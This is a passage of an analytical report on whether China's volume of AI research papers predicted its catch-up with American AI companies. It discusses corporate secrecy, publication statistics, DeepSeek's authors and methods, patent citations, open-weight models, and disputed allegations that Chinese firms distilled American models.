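2.44^0.55 ÷ 7.2^0.45 = 0.67

China would find better methods two-thirds as fast as the United States, despite having far more papers. With Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, where 0.2 applies to compute, China would instead be 1.4 times as fast. The two countries would be equally fast if the exponent on compute were about 0.31.

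The dispute over whether papers or chips matter more depends partly on a number that nobody has measured well. Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.2 reflects American research and development in general. It is probably too low for frontier AI companies, which spend far more on chips relative to staff than an ordinary research department does. Tadepalli's 0.45 comes from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and is a judgment about how research works, not an estimate from data on many companies.

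The calculation also assumes that each country must discover everything for itself. A Chinese laboratory can skip many failed experiments if an American one publishes what worked, or if the Chinese engineers can infer the method from the finished model. As methods spread more easily, a shortage of computing power for research does less to hold back a country that is behind, and a country gains less from writing the papers itself.

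## How much frontier research never appears as papers?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much of their research stays unpublished, but the amount has probably grown since 2022. There are probably too few unpublished papers to explain China's lead in paper counts. Their content matters more than their number, because companies have the strongest reason to withhold the methods that give them an advantage.

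### Why a leading company keeps its methods secret

Suppose a company discovers a way to train a model with half the usual compute. On a $200 million training run, it saves $100 million or gets a better model for the same money. If it publishes the method, every rival with enough chips can do the same. If it says nothing, it keeps the advantage until a rival makes the same discovery or hires someone who knows about it. Roughly:

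value of secrecy = value of the advantage per month × months until rivals have the method anyway

Publishing helps a company attract researchers who want recognition, and it lets outsiders find mistakes and improve the method for free. A company that is well behind loses little by publishing, and much less than the leader would, because its rivals probably already know most of what it knows.

A company's paper count can therefore fall while its research improves. Suppose a company produces 100 publishable results in one year and publishes 80% of them. A few years later it produces 200 but publishes only 30%, because more are commercially valuable. Its paper count has fallen from 80 to 60 even though its research output has doubled.

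AI companies used to be unusually open. For about a decade, they recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing, according to Semafor's February 2024 article *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the top companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

Google learned how much a paper can help a competitor after its researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. OpenAI then used the design for its GPT models (the T stands for Transformer). Mora reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has said the laboratory would not release such a paper today.

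### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Papers that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal valuable techniques became especially hard to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

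An embargo lowers a paper count only briefly. If DeepMind writes 100 affected papers a year at a steady pace, about 50 come out in the year the embargo starts and 100 in every year after that. The tougher review could lower the count for longer, because some papers may never come out.

The delay matters much more to competitors, because DeepMind may already have a better method by the time they read about one. In early December 2026, the best Chinese model trailed the best public American ones by three to five months, which is less than the six-month delay. If better methods raise efficiency sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six months of progress reduces the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.4.

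DeepMind may also have lost some staff because of its secrecy. In 2022–23 it made almost half of the research and advanced engineering hires by leading AI companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, according to figures that the data company Zeki gave Nolan. Zeki's founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

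But current and former employees also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic hired a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, more than any other company, and it is secretive about much of its research. Researchers may dislike publication limits, but they evidently still join companies that have them.

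### What Anthropic removed from an outside assessment

A company can keep even evidence about the speed of its research secret. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

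Anthropic had already relied on private evidence in its February 2026 risk report, part of which METR examines in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The report summarized results from internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models, but Anthropic kept much of the underlying evidence private.

These cases are better evidence of secrecy than a low paper count is, because an outside organization saw some of the material and confirmed that it was informative. They don't show how many papers the material would fill, and outsiders can't judge how much the redacted evidence would have helped a competitor.

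### Fewer company papers among the most cited

The clearest sign that companies are withdrawing from publishing is their falling share of the most influential papers. Each year, Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications and sorts them by type of institution. Industry produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. If companies' chance of placing a paper on the list had stayed the same, a change as large as the one from 2022 to 2024 would occur less than one time in 100. Measuring from 2022, the highest year, exaggerates the trend somewhat, but the fall from 2021 is also large.

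Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, although the total for industry was only six. The industry total must therefore exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other institutions, which Stanford HAI puts in separate categories. Companies produced fewer influential papers by themselves than before, but they still co-wrote some of the top 100. The 2024 papers have had less time to collect citations, so the ranking may still change.

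The United States' total in the top 100 fell by almost the same amount, from 58 in 2022 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 34 to 41. Secrecy at American companies may explain part of the US decline, since some of the largest corporate publishers are American. But Stanford HAI doesn't list the industry papers by country, so the similar declines could be a coincidence.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for authors who worked in industry. The share of experimental papers with at least one such author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since.

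A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, because the conferences themselves grew tenfold, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. That is an average of about 26% a year:

10^(1/10) = 1.26

At that rate, industry's share of papers would have to more than halve in three years for the number of industry papers to fall. Companies could have published more papers than ever while their share shrank, if universities increased their output faster.

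Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar turning point in funding. They searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for company names. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own publication channels. However, their measure differs slightly from company research, because it counts a university team with a Google grant but can miss a paper by Google employees that doesn't mention funding.

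Both conference studies place the peak before ChatGPT's release, so the commercial race that followed can't have started the decline. Growth in university research is a more likely cause of the early decline. The fall in highly cited company papers between 2022 and 2024 fits the secrecy explanation better.

Google and Microsoft led other companies in AI publications and citations between 2010 and 2023, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Yet OpenAI built GPT-4, the most capable model of 2023. Paper counts therefore did not predict the leader even among American companies, and the difference between university and company research can't explain why.

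### Published papers are getting more open while models get more secretive

A paper can describe a method without including everything readers need to use it. Papers often leave out details contained in the training code, the software that runs the training process. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Stanford HAI reports that by 2025, developers had not released the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and had made it open source for only four.

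By contrast, Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental conference papers mentioning openly available code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. From 2018 onward, papers with industry authors documented their experiments more thoroughly than purely academic papers did.

These trends can coexist because companies choose what to submit to conferences. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, by people who plan from the start to share their code, or may cover work that no longer gives the company a competitive edge. If so, published papers can become better documented even as companies hide more of their most valuable work, and anyone who judged the whole industry by its conference papers would wrongly conclude that it was becoming more open.

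The figure for training code doesn't directly measure unpublished research either. A company can explain its main ideas in a report and still withhold the code. It may also withhold code because cleaning it up for outsiders takes time, or because it only works on the company's own systems.

### What DeepSeek publishes, and why

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that shares its methods but not everything else. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it did not explain the training in detail and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to o1, along with its weights and a paper describing the training.

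The paper explains how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program rewards the correct ones. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes 16 answers. Four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the other answers provide the comparison, DeepSeek doesn't need to train a second large model to estimate how good each answer should be. A competent team with enough chips could try this after reading the paper.

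*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, making R1 the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. It also disclosed that turning its V3 model into R1 had cost about $294,000 in computing, on top of roughly $6 million for V3. Despite this detail, the R1 paper adds only one paper to a Chinese total of about 45,800 for a single year.

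In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its research. He argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when a technology is changing quickly, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage is what its team has learned. He said the company loses nothing by publishing, gains respect, and gives its engineers the satisfaction of seeing others build on their work.

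Those reasons also suit a company that is catching up. DeepSeek was little known outside China in 2024, and it had more to gain from recognition than from guarding methods the leading American companies might already have had. Liang might find his argument less convincing if DeepSeek had a method that would keep it ahead of OpenAI for a year.

Many other Chinese companies release their models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, as summarized in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, lists more than a dozen Chinese organizations that openly publish strong models, including Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robotics companies adopt AI cheaply, which strengthens the country's lead in manufacturing.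 This benefit to China's economy is not necessarily why any particular company publishes.

Open weights also don't show what data a model was trained on or which experiments failed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much 13 companies disclose about their flagship models.

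If the account of incentives above is right, Chinese companies should become more secretive as they approach the frontier. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, which fits this prediction, but one model is weak evidence, and Moonshot has continued to release weights for models much closer to the American leaders.

### Blogs, model cards and technical reports

Some research that seems to be missing is public but absent from bibliographic databases. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face publish mostly through their own channels. Jared Kaplan's December 2026 post about the compute behind Anthropic's models, for instance, contained important evidence on algorithmic progress. The databases are unlikely to include such a post, so it would add nothing to the American paper count.

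Databases include some company reports. Stanford HAI's data for 2024 contain about 62,500 documents from preprint servers and similar repositories, where companies often post technical reports. But some reports list a team or company as the author, and Stanford HAI gives group authorship as one reason a paper may have no known country. A report can therefore count toward the world total but not toward the total of the country that produced it.

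The best reason not to equate fewer papers with more secrecy is that one report can replace many papers. If a company used to publish ten papers about different parts of a model and now puts the same information in one long report, its count falls by nine.

Yet companies' own documents have also become less informative. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and added four companies that year, so not all of the fall can be attributed to secrecy. Comparing only the six companies scored every year avoids part of that problem. Among them, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

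Stanford HAI also notes that Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and that Google was late with the report and model card for Gemini 2.5. A model card describes a model's uses, test results and risks, but it may not explain how the company built the model. Across the industry, companies disclosed little about their training data or training compute, which are among the details competitors would most want.

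Adding blogs and reports to the databases would make paper counts more complete, but the counts would still leave out methods that companies keep secret.

### How many papers could be missing?

It is possible to estimate how much unpublished work would be needed to remove China's lead in papers. By Stanford HAI's count, China had about 45,800 AI papers in 2024 and the United States about 18,800, a difference of 27,000. Companies contributed roughly a quarter of the American papers, or about 4,600. To close the gap, they would have to be withholding:

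27,000 ÷ 4,600 = 5.9 papers for every one they publish

That seems like too many unpublished papers. Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026. Even if all of them had worked in the United States in 2024, they would have needed to produce an average of 1.3 unpublished papers each that year. Papers usually have several authors. With five per paper, the average employee would have had to contribute to more than six. Other American companies also do research, but Chinese companies presumably withhold some papers too, which would raise the number needed.

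Unpublished research is therefore a poor explanation for why China publishes more, but a much better one for why the count is such a weak measure of capability. An American company could withhold ten papers whose methods, together, let it train a model with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise need. Publishing them would raise the American total by about 0.05%, though they might be more useful to a rival than thousands of the papers already in the database.

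Nobody can reliably estimate how much research is missing, because outsiders don't know how many results the companies produce. Staff numbers are a poor guide. OpenAI's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, according to the Zeki figures in Nolan's report. If the number of papers they publish hasn't grown as fast, the companies may be withholding more research, or they may have hired people to build products. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that colleagues who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 suddenly found themselves building products for Google.

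Later discoveries don't reveal how much research went unpublished either. DeepSeek's R1 showed outsiders one way to train a reasoning model, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether o1 used the same method. DeepSeek may have rediscovered OpenAI's method or found a different one that gives similar results. Failed experiments are even harder to count because companies rarely describe them, though knowing what doesn't work can save a competitor a lot of compute.

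How much research each country's companies withhold is just as uncertain. American companies appear to withhold more than Chinese ones, but that impression comes partly from the long reports Chinese companies publish. A long report can still leave out the most important step, and readers may not notice until they try to reproduce the model.

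## Why did the gap narrow, and did China's research base play a part?

China's research base probably helped narrow the gap, because Chinese universities trained many of the people who built the country's best models. But those people also drew on foreign research, open-weight models and the outputs of American models, so the narrowing is only weak evidence that China's paper count was an early sign of its progress in AI.

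*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead over China at three years or more when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By early December 2026, the lead was about three to five months.

### The case for an early signal

The argument is that China's research base helped by training people. Chinese universities had published large numbers of AI papers for well over a decade before R1, so by 2023 the country had many people who could read about a new method, rebuild it and improve it. When OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that reasoning models worked, Chinese companies already employed these people or could hire them. If this is right, the papers were an early sign that China could build capable AI, even if nobody used their results, because the same universities produced the papers and trained the engineers.

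Elizabeth Economy and Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution made a similar argument about DeepSeek. They said China was investing heavily in basic science over a long period, an approach that had once worked for the United States.

The argument might also explain why China caught up when most countries did not. Developers in Europe and India could read the same papers and download the same open-weight models, and they had easier access to American chips. A large supply of trained researchers could have set China apart, although Europe has many of them too.

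Z.ai is the clearest example of university research turning into a competitive model. Its GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier in June 2026. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded the company in 2019, according to Caproasia. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* traces the company's core business to the university's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory. Tang is the company's chief scientist, and DIGITIMES reports that he also directs a Tsinghua research center for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses.

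Z.ai grew out of a single laboratory. A national total counts that laboratory's papers the same as any other papers, so it could not have shown which Chinese researchers would go on to build a strong model.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on where Chinese AI engineers come from. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, the database behind the OECD's paper counts, to find every institution where each of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers had studied or worked.

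They identified where 201 of the authors had worked. Of these, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions, and 197 (98%) had been at a Chinese institution at some point. Only 49 (24%) had been at an American one, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization with many institutes, had links with 53 of the authors.

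The authors with American experience were more accomplished than the rest, with a median citation count of 565, compared with 249 for all the DeepSeek authors. Papers they wrote at American universities would have added to the American paper count, although DeepSeek later benefited from their skills.

Johnston and Zegart repeated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 (53.5%) of the 271 with a known workplace had stayed in China throughout their careers. The overall result was therefore similar, but among the 31 people who had worked on every paper, the number who appeared to have spent their whole careers in China fell from 14 in 2025 to ten a year later. Some may have taken foreign posts in between, but all 31 were still writing DeepSeek's papers, so changes to the database are a more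 likely cause.

OpenAlex also seems to confuse some authors with other people of the same name. The American workplaces it lists for them include the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a children's hospital in Boston and a fuel cell manufacturer. These mistakes usually add false foreign experience, so the true share who stayed in China may be higher than 55%. But OpenAlex also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing, which could make the true share lower. The study also included people who weren't researchers. The V3 paper, for example, credits about 30 people who labeled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

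A more serious weakness is that the study has no comparison group. Most employees of any Chinese AI company probably trained in China, whether the company succeeds or fails. The study also can't show how many Chinese researchers the United States keeps, because it includes only people who contributed to a Chinese company's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

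Zegart and Johnston compared the academic records of DeepSeek's authors with those of the 265 people credited on a report about OpenAI's o1. The median o1 author had 338 citations, compared with 249 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's median was slightly higher on the h-index, which rewards having many well-cited papers, at 7 compared with 6. Despite these similar records, OpenAI built its reasoning model first.

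A frontier team also needs only a small part of a country's research base. The 211 DeepSeek authors with a publication record had an average of 61 works each. Even if no two of them had ever co-written a paper, that would be about 12,900 works over their careers, less than a third of the number of AI papers China published in 2024 alone. DeepSeek might have been able to hire the same people even if China had published far fewer papers.

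### Learning from other countries' research

A country can also gain from papers written in other countries. Patents are useful for tracing this because they list the earlier patents they build on. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents and used it on American patents from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023.

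China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford research center. With so many more Chinese patents to cite, a simple count of citations would exaggerate how useful inventors find them. Fang and colleagues therefore adjust for the number available:

reliance on US patents = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

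A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors cite the average American patent as often as the average Chinese one. Suppose they cite 1,000 American patents 300 times in total and 4,000 Chinese patents 600 times. The value is then 0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2, meaning they cite the average American patent twice as often.

By this measure, Chinese AI inventors rely on American patents far more than American AI inventors rely on Chinese patents. The imbalance is greater in AI than in other fields, because Chinese AI patents cite American patents more than other Chinese patents do, and American AI patents cite Chinese patents less than other American patents do. Citations in both directions have grown more common since 2005, despite political tension between the two countries.

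These results suggest that American research contributed to China's progress, but the evidence is indirect. The results cover citations between patents, not papers, and they end before R1. Patent examiners also add some citations, so a citation doesn't always mean the inventor learned from the earlier patent.

Fang and colleagues also studied patent citations, but their results don't show that Chinese universities are unusually useful to industry. Private Chinese companies had a propensity of only 0.212 to cite patents from research institutions, compared with 0.475 for American companies. The private Chinese companies were more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned companies combined (0.533) than from other private companies (0.467), which seems to support the early-signal argument, but state-owned companies account for 0.321 of the combined figure.

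A defender of the early-signal argument could also reply that foreign research only helps people who can use it. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, though OpenAI hadn't explained in detail how it trained the model. Epoch AI notes that a follower still has to work out which ideas matter and then run its own training, which might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for training the models they release. Chinese universities may therefore have taught people the skills to use American ideas, even if the universities' own papers contributed few of the ideas used.

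### Building on open-weight models

An open-weight model can save a company even more work than a paper can, because the company can start from a finished model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one popular explanation of how Chinese companies keep catching up. In this account, DeepSeek releases a strong base model, and the others close the remaining gap through post-training, the later stages that turn a text-predicting model into a useful assistant.

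Companies can build on one another's models. For example, along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs.

But DeepSeek's base models can't be the whole explanation for China's progress in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on the ECI. Moonshot may have borrowed ideas from older DeepSeek models, but it can't have built Kimi K2.6 from V4 Pro.

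Anyone can download these models, so they also don't explain why China in particular caught up. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer had a legal way to learn from Moonshot's Kimi. Open weights should help every follower and can help the leaders too.

### What American companies and officials allege about distillation

Strictly, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to each possible next word. American companies don't reveal these probabilities to customers, so a competitor instead sends the teacher many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to write similar ones. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is a form of synthetic data, which AI developers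 everywhere use.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes a small example of distillation from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In a November 2024 paper, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Their paper still counts as Chinese research, so work that depends on American models can raise China's paper count.

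American accusations of distillation began with DeepSeek. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to the company extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024. After R1's release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI might struggle to prove this.

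In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also said that the companies' apparent progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models.

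The US government made similar claims. In an April memo, the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

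DeepSeek denied part of this when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, telling the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it probably worked well enough without them.

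China's commerce ministry called the US government's accusations groundless in September 2026. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The reply doesn't address the specific claim about fraudulent accounts.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and was still pressing for tighter export controls in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chinese officials want to protect their companies from sanctions. Even so, Anthropic's detailed account and the Chinese papers that describe using American models make it very likely that a lot of distillation took place, though how much it helped is less clear.

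### How much could distillation explain?

Lambert estimates that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected:

16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = 164 billion to 410 billion tokens

This is many times the 20 billion tokens in a comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build. He thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most about 4 billion tokens, and he expects them to have a negligible effect on its models.

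That may be a little too dismissive. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens have been enough to distill R1 into another model. But Lambert's estimate for DeepSeek could be too high, and DeepSeek apparently used some of the exchanges to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, which would have added little to its models' general ability.

Epoch AI's own rough guess is that distillation could let a company match a model with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One way to judge how much that matters is to convert it into months. If better methods make training sixfold more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should reach the same level after:

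ln(10) ÷ ln(6) × 12 = 15 months

Now suppose that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. This is worth:

ln(3) ÷ ln(6) × 12 = 7 months

That would leave a lag of about eight months, close to the seven months that Chinese models took, on average, to pass the major American records set after GPT-4. So distillation could plausibly explain the whole difference between the lag expected from a tenfold shortage of compute and the lag researchers measure.

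But more efficient engineering that saved the same amount would produce the same result. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies learn each new method as soon as American ones do, when they actually learn it later. It ignores growth in China's own computing power as well. The calculation therefore shows that distillation may have been important, but not that it was the main cause.

Distillation probably wasn't the only cause either, because it doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese companies mainly use answers from American models to give their own models a better starting point for reinforcement learning. They could pay Chinese experts to write such answers instead, but that would be slower and more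 expensive.

A distilled model may outperform the original in some areas. The White House memo said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance, but *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample in cybersecurity. Lambert also argues that distillation doesn't permanently limit Chinese models. Outperforming the original takes good research as well as good data, so evidence of distillation doesn't rule out a contribution from China's universities.

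### Getting more from fewer chips

Chinese companies also found ways to use their chips more efficiently. One of the main ways was the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only a few of a model's many small networks, or experts. A very large model then needs only as much computation as a much smaller one.

DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token. DeepSeek's previous large model used all of its 67 billion. V2 should therefore need almost 70% fewer operations to train on the same amount of text. DeepSeek reported that training costs fell by 42.5%, probably because spreading the model's experts (its specialized subnetworks) across many chips means moving more data between them. This is still a large saving for a company short of chips.

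V2 also compresses the notes a model keeps about earlier text while it writes. This cut the memory needed for these notes by 93% and, together with V2's other changes, raised the model's maximum text-generation speed to almost six times that of its predecessor. Faster generation reduces the computing time needed for reinforcement learning, because most of the computing power in that stage goes into writing the answers the model then learns from.

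Reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds capability without requiring people to write out reasoning for the model to copy, because a program checks the answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any reasoning examples. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave R1 some examples before the reinforcement learning. Turning V3 into R1 cost only about 5% of the $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on V3's final training run.

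These figures understate DeepSeek's costs because they leave out failed experiments and chip purchases. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true computing cost of V3 at nearly half a billion dollars. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to many small improvements in software and training, and to advanced chips it obtained through gaps and delays in export controls.

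Efficient methods also help the companies that already have the most chips. American developers can use anything DeepSeek publishes, and if everyone becomes twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. For efficiency to narrow the gap, Chinese companies had to gain efficiency faster than American ones, or use methods that help more when chips are scarce.

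Of the four rival explanations, this one best fits the early-signal argument, because it depends on the skill of Chinese engineers. DeepSeek's methods have also influenced researchers elsewhere. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 may have inspired almost all research in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models.

### What each explanation predicts

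The explanations make different predictions about what will happen if American companies block distillation, or if Chinese companies lose access to foreign chips.

| Main cause of the narrowing | If distillation stops | If chips become scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained researchers | Little lasting change | Progress slows because researchers can run fewer experiments |
| Published foreign methods | Little change unless American companies also publish less | Companies take longer to test and copy new methods |
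| Open-weight models | Little change while at least one strong company keeps releasing weights | Companies share base models more |
| Distillation | The gap widens, most of all for the heaviest users | The gap widens, since a student model still needs training |
| Efficient engineering | Little change | The gap widens, but by less than the loss of chips would suggest |

Both changes were under way by late 2026, and the early evidence is mixed. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better protection against distillation was part of the reason. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also faced delays. If these reports are right, distillation still mattered to Z.ai, even though it has unusually close ties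 to one of China's best universities.

Z.ai still released another model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times larger. Until outsiders test that claim, it is only weak evidence that better engineering can make up for losing American data.

Moonshot's latest release fits the distillation explanation less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out in the autumn, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in July. The gap therefore narrowed after months of public accusations against the company. But Moonshot could have collected its data before the safeguards improved, so its next model will be a better test.

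The new chip restrictions are too recent to have had much effect. Since November 19, the US has required a license for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Z.ai's source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

The two restrictions arrived together, so a wider gap in 2027 wouldn't show which of them had caused it. We could learn more by comparing companies. DeepSeek seems to have used Claude far less than MiniMax did. If distillation was the main cause of the narrowing, and the two companies have similar access to chips and other American models, MiniMax should slow down much more. If both keep up after losing access to the outputs of American models, the case that China's own research base helped narrow the gap will be considerably stronger.

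### How well the early-signal argument holds up

A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the evidence better, since distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's own methods saved a lot of computing power. That leaves an important role for skilled people, most of whom trained in China.

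But a large research base evidently isn't enough. Europe publishes more AI papers than the United States, and India publishes about as many, yet neither has kept as close to the frontier as China. Their researchers could use foreign papers and open-weight models too. So China must also have had something Europe and India lacked, perhaps companies willing to spend heavily on general-purpose models.

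The research base also can't explain how quickly the gap changed. Chinese companies took 18 months to pass GPT-4, four to pass o1-mini and nine to pass o3. The number of trained researchers in China can't have risen and fallen that quickly. Changes this fast are more likely to come from individual releases, or from a new method that some companies learn before others.

The papers were therefore an early sign, visible by 2015, that China would have enough trained people to compete. But they did not indicate when Chinese models would come close to American ones, which companies would build them, or how much those companies would depend on American models.

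## What does research output reveal about a country, and which measures reveal most?

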